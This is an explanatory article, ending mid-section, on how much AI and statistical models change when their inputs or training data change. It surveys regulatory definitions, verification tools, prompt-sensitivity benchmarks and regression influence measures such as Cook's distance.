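# Robustness as stability: how much an AI model changes when its inputs or its training data change

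## What robustness means here and how official guidance uses the word

In statistics and machine learning, a model or method is robust if its results change little when its circumstances change a little. The term is vague unless one specifies which circumstances and which results. Engineers who test image classifiers usually mean blurred or tampered images. Statisticians have also long asked how much an estimate depends on the particular data used to produce it. Bank and insurance supervisors tend to care most about whether a model that worked last year still works this year.

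Under one definition, an AI model is robust if it gives consistent predictions for similar inputs and its parameters stay stable when developers train it on different data from the same source. The first condition describes a finished model, while the second describes the training procedure, since checking it requires training the model more than once.

### Training a model, and training it again

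A predictive model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. For example, a lender's model might estimate the chance that an applicant will repay by taking facts such as income and existing debt, multiplying each by a parameter, adding up the results and converting the total into a probability. A regression model of this kind may have ten parameters, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions, but in both the formula is complete once the parameters have their values.

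Training is the search for good values. The developer supplies past cases with known outcomes, called the training set, and chooses a loss, which is a score for how wrong a prediction is. A program then adjusts the parameters to bring the average loss over the training set as low as it can. In symbols, let xᵢ stand for the facts about case i, yᵢ for its outcome, f_θ for the formula with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss. With n cases, training looks for the θ that minimises

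(1/n) × [ ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ) ].

A model can have a low loss on its training set and still misjudge new cases, a problem called overfitting. If every 37-year-old in the lender's records happened to default, a model with enough parameters can fit that coincidence along with the real pattern, and it will then misjudge the next 37-year-old who applies. Developers guard against overfitting by holding some cases back from training and measuring accuracy on those.

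The second part of the definition depends on the fact that the training set is also just one of many samples the lender could have drawn. Suppose the file holds 10,000 loans. If different people had happened to apply, or different records had survived a change of computer system, the lender would have another 10,000 loans from the same population, and training on them would produce different parameters. The lender has only one file, so it cannot look up how different those parameters would be.

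It can estimate the answer with refits, which are models trained again by the same procedure on a different subset or resample of the data, or with a different seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the starting values of a neural network's weights and the order in which the examples are used. In ordinary linear regression the seed makes no difference, because the loss has a single lowest point (unless some inputs duplicate others) and every run ends there. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the starting values affect which one a run reaches. Two people who use the same data and code but different seeds will therefore usually get different networks.

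Two standard techniques refit a model many times. Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts and repeatedly trains the model on four and tests it on the remaining one. The bootstrap imitates fresh samples by drawing new training sets of the original size from the data, with replacement. Each new set repeats some loans and leaves out roughly 37 percent of them.

### The definition in symbols, and what it leaves out

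θ(S, r) denotes the parameters that training produces from the training set S with the seed r. Input stability means that, for a fixed θ, the predictions f_θ(x) and f_θ(x′) are close whenever the inputs x and x′ are close. Parameter stability means that θ(S, r) is close to θ(S′, r′) when S and S′ are two training sets from the same source. The seeds r and r′ may also differ.

Each use of "close" in the definition depends on a choice of how to measure distance. A difference of 100 euros in annual income is small by most standards, but adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The raw distance between two sets of parameters also depends on the units of the data, because a coefficient of 0.002 on income in euros is equivalent to a coefficient of 2 on income in thousands of euros. The definition specifies "the same source" because it concerns only the variation that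 comes from random sampling. If S comes from an economic boom and S′ from a recession, a large change in the parameters may be the right response.

It also leaves out two quantities that a user of the model might care about more than the parameters. The first is how much the prediction for a given case changes between refits, from f_θ(S,r)(x) to f_θ(S′,r′)(x). If this change is small, the model has prediction stability. The second is average accuracy over many cases.

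When a model is refit, its parameters, predictions and average accuracy can change by quite different amounts. Suppose the lender's data contain both monthly income and annual income, and the second is always twelve times the first. A refit that puts a weight of 12 on monthly income and 0 on annual income gives every applicant the same score as a refit with weights of 0 and 1, even though the parameters are very different. Predictions can also change while average accuracy stays the same. Suppose two refits each make the wrong yes-or-no decision for 100 out of 1,000 applicants. Both are 90 percent accurate, but in the extreme case where they have no errors in common, they make opposite decisions for 200 applicants.

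With three things to vary and three to watch, there are nine combinations:

| What varies | Parameters | Individual predictions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with one fixed model | No change possible | Input stability (first part of the definition) | Accuracy on noisy, altered or unusual inputs |
| Training data | Parameter stability (second part of the definition); influence of given examples on a parameter | Prediction stability; algorithmic stability; flip rate; influence of given examples on a prediction | Spread of the scores from cross-validation |
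| Seed | Parameter stability with the data held fixed | Flip rate between seeds | Spread of the scores between seeds |

The flip rate is the share of cases whose predicted class or decision differs between two refits. It is 20 percent for the lender's 200 applicants. Algorithmic stability, the mathematical form of prediction stability, is a bound on how far removing or replacing one training example can change the result. Influence is the change in a parameter or a prediction caused by removing or reweighting particular training examples.

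Predictive multiplicity occurs when models with about equal accuracy give different predictions for individual cases. It does not fit in a single row because the models may differ in their training sample, random seed or type of formula. Bagging, which averages the predictions of many models refitted on resampled data, makes individual predictions more stable but does not produce a single stable set of parameters.

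### Robustness as steady performance, stability as steady output

Regulators and standards bodies have written mostly about the top row of that table, and they do not agree on terminology. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a research project on how to approve machine learning for aircraft. The project's slides, EASA (2023), list several robustness tasks, including aligning the definitions in the agency's papers with those in the international standard ISO/IEC 24029.

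The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, defines robustness and stability in terms of performance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) collects good practices from a mid-2024 review of selected banks. It defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to reach its desired level of performance under real-world conditions, and stability as consistent performance across a representative range of real-world scenarios. Both definitions concern average accuracy. The lender whose two refits contradict each other on 200 applicants could satisfy both, since the refits perform equally well.

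The international standards organisations ISO and IEC separate the terms more sharply. The draft third part of their 24029 series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances, and stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". Stability therefore concerns individual outputs rather than performance. The draft's statistical measures include the drop in performance under disturbance, the response to one chosen disturbance, and more specialised measures such as the curvature of the network's response.

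The draft's idea of robustness is wider than the two-part definition. In one of its examples, a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of male and female speakers is used where 80 percent of the speakers are men. If it performs differently on the two groups, its measured performance changes, and ISO/IEC count this as a robustness concern. The two-part definition does not cover this change, because the model is the same and transcribes any given recording exactly as before.

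Spain's AI supervision agency revised its guide to robustness in December 2025. The guide defines stability as the degree to which a system's output may change, in a controlled manner, when its inputs vary within a specific domain (AESIA, 2025). It defines sensitivity in nearly the same way but with more emphasis on numerical limits, using the example of an insulin pump whose doses must stay inside the manufacturer's recommended range. The two terms seem to describe the same property, input stability, first as a general aim and then as a threshold.

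AESIA also distinguishes local checks from global ones. A local check covers inputs close to the tested cases. For instance, a system that recognises a car in a photograph must still recognise it after a five-degree rotation. A global check gives a guarantee over every valid input. The guide recommends both for high-risk systems, and one of its worked examples changes a few words in written complaints to see whether the classification stays the same.

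Two other properties in the guide are closer to stability under refitting. Reliability is the consistency between initial and later estimates. This definition is broad enough to cover a second round of training, but it does not specify what has changed between the two estimates. Relevance is the size of each input's effect on the output. AESIA notes that different models can disagree on relevance and still both be valid, so any protocol for comparing them needs a way to settle discrepancies, such as a vote. This is close to predictive multiplicity, except that the models disagree on the reasons for predictions rather than on the predictions themselves.

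### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Spanish guide is meant to help companies comply with Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Article, which AESIA reproduces in full, does not define robustness. Its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The fourth paragraph requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

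Two requirements concern training data. Providers of systems that continue to learn in service must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems must, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training set. No requirement covers the ordinary case, in which the training data change only because they are a different sample from the same population.

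The duty of consistent performance can be read either to cover decisions that change with retraining or to leave them out. Suppose a provider retrains a hiring model every quarter, and its accuracy holds steady but it rejects a different set of candidates each time. The provider has arguably performed consistently "in those respects", because the respects are levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A lawyer for one of the candidates might answer that robustness is on that list and that decisions which change with each retraining are not robust. A technical standard may narrow the meaning. AESIA expect the European draft prEN 18229-2 to become the basis for assessing accuracy and robustness under the Act, once the standards bodies adopt it.

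The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

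### Which tests the guidance lists

The most detailed lists of tests come from insurance, perhaps because actuaries were validating models long before those models were called AI. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, published its suggestions in *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). The International Actuarial Association, a worldwide federation of actuarial associations, followed in November 2025 with an educational paper, *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems*. The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which sets British actuarial standards, had already revised its *Technical Actuarial Guidance* in October 2024 with AI in mind.

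| Text | Tests listed under robustness or stability | Where training on different data comes in |
|---|---|---|
| MAS | Sensitivity analysis; stability of data and predictions over time; sub-population analysis; error analysis; stress testing | Cross-validation, as a guard against overfitting |
| IAIS | Out-of-sample testing; benchmarking; sensitivity analysis; adversarial, stress, data diversity and edge case testing; concept drift; interoperability | Retraining, as a response to drift |
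| IAA | Added noise; adversarial examples; stress tests under varying data distributions | Cross-validation, as a test of accuracy |
| FRC | Training on different but similar data; training on substantially different data; comparison with another model; varied training settings; a different weight on the pandemic years | A stability test in its own right |

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake, and concept drift is change over time in the data a model receives. Most of the other tests keep one model fixed and change its inputs.

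Cross-validation is unusual because anyone who runs it already has refitted models. IAA describe the procedure under accuracy. The developer splits the data into k subsets, trains on all but one, validates on the one left out, and repeats this k times. With k equal to five, this produces five models trained on overlapping but different data. The developer usually then averages the five scores and discards the models. With little extra work, the developer could run all five on a common set of cases and check whether they make the same decision about each person. Neither IAA, in their account of accuracy and robustness, nor MAS, in their list of tests, suggest this check. MAS list cross-validation as one of several protections against overfitting, along with preferring simpler models and checking that the important inputs make business sense.

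MAS uses "stability analysis" for a different kind of test, in which banks compare training data from an earlier period with test data from more recent periods and examine how the differences affect performance. The model stays fixed while the population changes. This is useful to a bank, but it doesn't measure how the model would have differed if it had been trained on another sample from the earlier period.

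The IAIS list's entry on drift advises insurers to retrain and validate their models regularly "to maintain robustness". This is sound advice for average accuracy. But each retraining can also change the model's parameters and give individual customers different answers, so under the two-part definition the remedy for one kind of fragility can bring out the other. Validating the new model's accuracy will not reveal these changes, so insurers would also need to compare its predictions with the old model's.

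### Guidance that asks for a second training run

The British guidance goes further by including an example on stability. When the FRC (2024) announced the revision, it also named bias, communication and governance as subjects of the new examples. The starting point is the FRC's general actuarial standard, TAS 100, which defines model governance as including, for example, "appropriate checks to ensure the stability of model outputs". In the example, an actuary is developing a neural network to estimate national mortality rates and has to decide what such checks should be.

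In the first check, the actuary effectively refits the model, training it on a different set of data expected to show similar mortality trends and looking for "broadly similar results". This belongs in the cell for training data and individual predictions, or at least predictions for groups of people, since the outputs are mortality rates for different cohorts. The example gives no figure for "broadly similar" and leaves the choice of data to judgement. A random half of the same death records would be a fresh draw from the same source. But if the records came from a neighbouring country or another decade, a disagreement between the two models could reflect either sampling luck or a real difference between the populations, even if the actuary had expected similar trends.

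The remaining checks go beyond the two-part definition. In one, the actuary trains the model on substantially different data, synthetic if necessary, to learn how it might behave after a shock. Another compares the results with those of the CMI model, a standard British method for projecting mortality. A third varies the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, to see whether the outputs change disproportionately. The last gives a different weight to deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes it an influence test because it reweights a known group of training examples and records what changes.

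Neither list of stability tests includes varying the random seed. In a separate example, on claims reserves, the developer of a neural network records the seeds so that a reviewer can repeat the random processes, and MAS list seed values among the details that banks document for the same purpose. Recording a seed makes one training run repeatable but does not show how much the model would change with another seed. The actuary with the mortality model decides not to demonstrate reproducibility, reasoning that no rule applying to the work requires it.

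How the actuary reports the results is more debatable. The actuary tells the model's users that stability testing took place and that he or she is satisfied, but provides the detailed results only on request, because they might obscure more important information about accuracy. This concern has some merit because a board given twenty pages of refit comparisons may miss the most important number. But without a figure, "stable" could mean that rates for the over-90s moved by 1 percent between refits or by 15 percent, and the board would not know what to ask about.

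None of this is binding in detail, since the FRC calls its guidance persuasive rather than prescriptive and the checks come from an illustration. Aviation guidance may also be starting to cover refits. EASA lists the verification of "an ML algorithm and model robustness/stability" among the tasks of the research project behind its slides. That wording includes refits because a learning algorithm, as distinct from the model it produces, can be stable only across several trainings. In a later paper on its approach to AI, EASA says that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it.

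None of the four lists of tests compares the parameters of refitted models, although the second part of the definition literally calls for it. The "robustness score" in the IAA paper measures resilience to small changes in a model's inputs or parameters, so it involves changing the parameters rather than observing how they change. The same paper names "Feature Importance Stability" among its tools for explaining models but doesn't describe it. In an example about motor insurance, the FRC says traditional regression models are easy to understand partly because their coefficients are readable. An actuary can plot them and check with subject experts that each effect has a sensible direction and size. That check uses the coefficients from a single fit. If one of them would change sign on another sample of policyholders, the experts are approving an effect whose direction depends on chance in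 the sample. A stability test that compares only outputs can miss this, because two sets of coefficients may give almost the same premiums.

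## Consistent predictions for similar inputs

Most of the tests in official guidance check input stability, the first half of the two-part definition. To make the property exact, a tester has to choose a distance d between inputs, a radius δ within which inputs count as similar, and a tolerance ε for the prediction. A model with parameters θ is then stable at an input x if

|f_θ(x′) − f_θ(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ.

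If the model outputs a class rather than a number, the condition is that the class stays the same.

Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros an 80 percent chance of repaying, and the lender chooses a radius of 500 euros and a tolerance of one percentage point. The model is stable for this applicant if every otherwise identical person earning between 29,500 and 30,500 euros gets between 79 and 81 percent. The lender can also fix the tolerance and look for the largest radius at which the model is still stable.

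The Lipschitz condition, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, replaces the radius and the tolerance with a single number L:

|f_θ(x′) − f_θ(x)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair x and x′.

If the predicted chance never changes by more than 0.002 percentage points per euro of income, then 500 euros can change it by at most one percentage point. The smallest valid bound L is the steepest slope anywhere in the model, so a single steep spot makes the whole model look sensitive. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses related mathematics to explain why rewording a prompt changes a language model's answer. It treats the model as a function and uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change in output as slope times change in input.

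A guarantee at one x is local, while a Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs is global. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) notes that local properties are easier to specify, so testers verify them more often. A global property needs a valid range for each input variable. Those ranges are feasible to define for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, where each variable has a meaning, but much harder for the individual pixels of a photograph.

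Both formulas contain the word "every", which makes them worst-case conditions. An average-case measure draws x′ at random from the neighbourhood and records the mean change, or the share of cases in which the class changes. If one neighbour in 10,000 gets a different class, the average is almost perfect, but the worst-case condition fails. The average is a reasonable guide to accidental changes such as typing errors, but a poor guide to applicants who adjust their figures until the answer changes.

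### What counts as similar

Whether two inputs count as similar depends on the choice of distance measure, d. Suppose two loan applicants differ by 500 euros in income and 500 euros in debt. They are 500 euros apart if the lender uses the largest single difference, and 1,000 euros apart if it adds the differences up. With a radius of 600 euros, they count as similar only under the first measure.

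To measure how similar two texts are, a tester can count the changed words or compare the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent sentences. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes a method that embeds a sentence and several rewordings of it, encloses the resulting points in a geometric shape, and verifies that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the shape. The shape also contains points that don't match any rewording, and perhaps some that match sentences with a different meaning. *NLP Verification* calls this mismatch the "embedding gap".

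A tester can instead count inputs as similar if they mean the same thing, and change only their form. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) uses three families of these changes: social register (politeness, greetings, hedging), surface noise (spacing, punctuation, capitals) and structural rewriting (a longer or shorter prompt, or a question turned into a command). The families were chosen so that stability under one does not imply stability under another. A tester who reports that a model is stable under rewording therefore needs to say which kind of rewording was tested.

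### Changing 5 percent of the words

AESIA gives the example of a provider that has built a classifier to separate true complaints from false ones. In its risk analysis, the provider notes that a few keywords might cause the classifier to misclassify a complaint. Classifying a true complaint as false is the more serious error, because nobody then deals with the complaint properly.

The provider selects equal numbers of complaints labelled true and false from its verification data, and takes a broad, general list of Spanish words. From each complaint it generates new ones by changing 5 percent of the words at random. It then compares the classifier's responses to the new and original complaints.

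In a 200-word complaint, 5 percent is ten words. Changing ten words like "very" and "then" may do no harm, but a random change can also remove the "not" from "I did not sign the contract", and the classifier may then be right to change its answer. A provider who counts every changed answer as a fault will overstate the instability, so someone should read a sample of the complaints whose class changed. The provider should also count changes from true to false separately from changes from false to true, since the former do more damage. The example doesn't set the number of variants per complaint or an acceptable share of changed answers.

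No provider can test every variant. If replacements come from a list of 5,000 words, a 200-word complaint has about 10⁵³ variants with ten words replaced. If the provider tests 300 random variants and the class never changes, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the variants would change the class. This is useful for estimating average behaviour, but up to 10⁵¹ variants could still change the class.

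### What statistical, empirical and formal tests can establish

The calculation with 300 variants is a statistical test, which gives a stated level of confidence that a property reaches a target. AESIA classifies tests that rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement, such as field trials, as empirical. These can uncover failures that nobody thought to simulate, but they show how the system behaves only in the scenarios people tried. Formal methods try to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region, and they end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. According to ISO/IEC, statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it takes formal analysis.

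A toy network shows how a stability proof works and why it can fail. Suppose two units each receive the same input x and output x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the network subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The result is always 0. A simple verifier that uses only the fact that x lies between −1 and 1 computes that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. If the tolerance is 0.1, this verifier cannot prove stability, even though the network is stable. A better verifier splits the range at zero. Both units output 0 below zero and x above it, so the difference is 0 on each side and the proof succeeds.

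Real verifiers combine bounding and splitting on a much larger scale. The tool α,β-CROWN, which does so on graphics processors, won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical task, in which a tool receives a network that recognises handwritten digits, one image, a limit on how far the image may change, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result. Guessing therefore improves a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than about 94 percent of the time.

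To handle larger networks, some methods give only probabilistic guarantees. One competing tool, NNV, includes such a technique, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Even a full proof may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. For inputs very close to a boundary, the verdict on a counterexample can depend on the software that runs the network. The 2026 organisers fixed one reference version of that software to make such verdicts repeatable, but concede that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

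AESIA also calls a weaker check on the complaints classifier "formal". The provider counts word frequencies in a control group of complaints, constructs a function that gives the right result for each of them, and compares the classifier's predictions with the function's, both inside and outside the group. This may well expose odd predictions. But outside the control group the function can be wrong too, and the check doesn't prove anything about all complaints within a given distance.

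### Constant models, cut-offs and look-alikes

A model that gives every applicant an 80 percent chance of repaying satisfies the definition with a tolerance of zero, but it is useless. Stability scores therefore need to be reported alongside accuracy. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how consistently language models grade other models' work. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the correct answer always came first in paired comparisons, and most of the models earned a perfect consistency score that reflected only the layout. The new version alternates the order. By design, a model that is wrong in the same way under both wordings of a prompt still scores as perfectly stable, so the paper reports accuracy separately.

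Perfect stability can be a fault even when no answer is wrong. Some researchers use language models to stand in for survey respondents, and a model used this way should be as inconsistent as people are. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that on one set of questions about values, people answer consistently across paraphrases about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models it compares with them do so 100 percent of the time.

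Cut-offs cause a different difficulty. Under a rule that admits people from the age of 18, someone who turns 18 today gets a different answer from someone who turns 18 tomorrow, as they should. The rule therefore fails the definition for any radius of a day or more. The same problem arises beyond legal limits. If a classifier never changes its answer within a radius δ of any input, raising the age from 10 to 60 in steps shorter than δ never changes the answer, so a 10-year-old and a 60-year-old get the same one. When steps this small connect all the inputs, a globally stable classifier must give every input the same answer.

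Every useful classifier on such inputs must therefore be unstable somewhere. A tester can exempt inputs close to the known cut-offs, or define the distance so that people on opposite sides of a legal limit never count as similar. ISO/IEC advise using stability properties only where the expected behaviour is regular.

The hardest cases are inputs that look alike but differ in the one fact that matters. Two requests for penicillin may be identical except that one patient's notes contain "allergic" and the other's "not allergic". A model that treats both requests alike is stable but dangerous. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this problem in current language models. In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a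 riddle whose key condition had changed. To rule out such errors, the distance d would have to reflect which differences matter for the task, but identifying those differences is much of what the model is meant to do.

### How much rewording changes a language model's answers

Older language models could be very sensitive to the wording of a prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama-2-70B-chat's accuracy differed by 45 percentage points between its best and worst prompts. However, some of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring rather than the models. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates. With rigid scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one science test had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another language model judged whether each answer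 meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their human check supports this for average accuracy but less so for individual answers. Annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The models always output the most likely next word, so random sampling does not explain the difference.

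If a model answers almost every question correctly under two prompts, few of its answers can have switched between right and wrong. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, with a minimal prompt, a detailed one, and one requiring only a letter as the answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent. Between the first two prompts, at most 2.6 percent of its answers can have switched, the sum of its two error rates. A small model's scores were also close, at 56.7 and 57.9 percent, but up to 85 percent of its answers could have switched.

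Typing errors and formatting changes often reduce accuracy more than paraphrasing does. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
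|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may have made them easier to read than ones written by people. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a single type of change altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases, so a buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard may be relying partly on the leaderboard's formatting.

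Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts. One part comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for a model, and the other from questions that the model gets right or wrong depending on the wording. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variation in most downloadable models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers might have changed if the model had been asked again in the same words.

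JudgeSense deals with that problem by repeating the prompts. Bellibatlu and colleagues had 25 models grade 880 items under two wordings of an instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and then issued the same instructions again. They measured the effect of rewording as the drop in agreement between a model's answers when the instruction was reworded rather than repeated. When rating the coherence of summaries from one to five, Claude Haiku gave the same rating 99.8 percent of the time when the instruction was repeated, but only 79.2 percent of the time when it was reworded. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18 points on coherence, 6 on factual accuracy, and 3 to 5 on choosing the better of two texts. This measure is misleading when a model's answers vary even under the same wording. Rewording barely lowered agreement on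 coherence for one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only because its ratings matched just 63 percent of the time when the instruction was repeated. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude results where agreement on repeated instructions is below 90 percent. They had no independent reviewer check that the paired instructions call for the same judgement.

The newest models do better, but their stability varies. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 of them on 136 groups of four closely related questions, all easy for people, giving each model six attempts at each question. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8 percent of single attempts and scored 92.4 percent on the strictest measure. The figures were 93.4 and 73.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2,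 and 68.7 and 18.6 percent for the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since independent errors at Astra's rate would leave only 70 percent of the groups without a failure. Astra does better than that because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. The correct answer may differ within a group, so the score measures whether a model is reliably correct, not whether it always gives the same answer. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the failure rates higher than they would be in everyday use. Still, the 12 best models showed the kind of local instability the definition describes. In most groups where one of these models failed at all, it failed on exactly one question and answered the three similar questions correctly on every attempt.

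### Smooth models that move, jagged models that stay

All these measurements are taken on models that have already been trained, so they don't measure what another round of training would produce. Two small insurance models show that a model's stability when its inputs change is independent of its stability when its training data change.

Suppose claims for new houses always cost 500 euros, while claims for 100-year-old houses cost 100 or 900 euros with equal probability. An insurer fits a straight line to one claim from each group. If the old house's claim cost 900 euros, the model predicts 500 + 4 × age euros. If it cost 100 euros, the model predicts 500 − 4 × age euros. Either way the model is smooth, since one more year of age changes the prediction by only 4 euros. But refitting it on another sample from the same source can reverse the sign of the coefficient and move the prediction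 for 100-year-old houses from 900 euros to 100.

Suppose an insurer predicts yearly flood claims on a street where the even-numbered houses back onto a river. Owners of even-numbered houses each claim exactly 400 euros a year, and owners of odd-numbered houses claim nothing. The insurer's model has two parameters, the average claim for even numbers and the average for odd numbers. Every training set with at least one house from each side gives the values 400 and 0, so every refit is identical. Yet if the insurer measures similarity by house number, the prediction jumps by 400 euros between number 12 and number 13, and again between 13 and 14.

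## Stable parameters when the training data vary

The second half of the definition is meant to catch models like the insurer's straight line, whose slope depends on a single claim. It rests on three premises: the training data are one draw from a source that could have produced others; parameters that would have been different with another draw reflect the draw as well as the source; and nobody should rely on a model that reflects the draw. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) express the same worry about research findings. They write that a conclusion that changes when an analyst drops very few data points "might hinge on the particular data at hand".

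A dataset is rarely a purely random draw. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that survey teams fail to find some households, that others refuse to answer, and that some answers get lost in processing. The people a policy later affects also differ from the people in the study, if only because time has passed. A test that imitates only random sampling may therefore understate how different the next dataset will be.

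In every model, changes in the parameters reflect the particular draw of training data to some degree, so their size should be judged against what the user needs to know. This doesn't hold for the lender's monthly and annual incomes, where very different weights give the same model. Stable parameters don't prove that a model is right, either. If the lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved, every draw leaves out the people it rejected, and the coefficients can agree across draws and still all be wrong.

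Whether to avoid a model with unstable parameters depends on its use. An actuary who asks experts to approve the sign of each coefficient should avoid one. A shop that only wants next week's sales forecast can safely ignore the coefficients, but only while the forecasts are good and the data keep their present pattern.

### What one row does to a regression

In linear regression, an analyst can calculate exactly how much the coefficients would change without a given training example, and doesn't have to refit the model to do so. Let X be the table of predictors, with one row xᵢ per case, let β̂ be the fitted coefficients, and let rᵢ be the residual, which is the true outcome minus the predicted one. Removing row i changes the coefficients by

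β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = xᵢᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the row's leverage, which measures how unusual the row's predictors are and lies between 0 and 1. The leverages of all the rows sum to the number of coefficients. The formula for removing one row is decades old, and Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give a version for removing several rows at once.

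Suppose a garage has records of four repairs that took 1, 2, 2 and 4 days and cost 2, 4, 4 and 3 thousand euros. It fits the model cost = β × days, for which XᵀX is the sum of the squared days, 25. The best β is 1.2. The three shorter jobs all cost 2 thousand euros a day, so without the four-day job β would be 2. The formula gives the same difference. The four-day job has a residual of 3 − 4.8 = −1.8 and a leverage of 16/25 = 0.64, so including it changes β by (4 × −1.8 / 25) / 0.36 = −0.8.

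The two-day jobs have residuals almost as large, at 1.6, but removing one of them changes β by only 0.15. A row with high leverage pulls the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual. An analyst who looks only for large residuals can therefore miss the row that changes β most.

Cook's distance, named after the statistician R. Dennis Cook, combines the changes in all p coefficients into one number:

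Dᵢ = (β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ)ᵀ XᵀX (β̂ − β̂₋ᵢ) / (p s²),

where s² is the estimated variance of the noise. For the four-day repair it is 0.8² × 25 / 3, or about 5.3, and a common rule of thumb is to inspect any row above 1. The top of the fraction equals the sum of the squared changes in the predictions for all the training cases. Cook's distance therefore doesn't depend on the units of the predictors, but it also measures prediction stability more than parameter stability. If two coefficients change by large amounts that cancel out, it stays small.

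The influence function answers a slightly different question, namely what happens when a row counts for a little less. Give every row a weight of 1 and reduce one of the weights slightly. The coefficients then change at the rate

ψᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵢ rᵢ,

which is the row's influence score. This is the exact formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. For an ordinary row among thousands, hᵢ is close to zero and the two nearly agree. For the four-day repair the influence score is −0.29, while the true change is −0.8. Statisticians use the approximation anyway because they can calculate it for many models that have no exact removal formula, such as logistic regression.

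Broderick and colleagues explain that influence scores also give a standard error for the coefficient, the usual measure of its uncertainty, which is the square root of ψ₁² + … + ψₙ². For the garage, this is 0.34, close to the 0.35 from the textbook formula. So for a plain regression on independent random draws, the standard error already measures parameter stability. If two analysts each collect a sample of the same size, their coefficients will typically differ by about 1.4 standard errors. Refitting is more useful for models without a reliable standard error, and for changes in the data that aren't random.

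### Two nearly identical predictors

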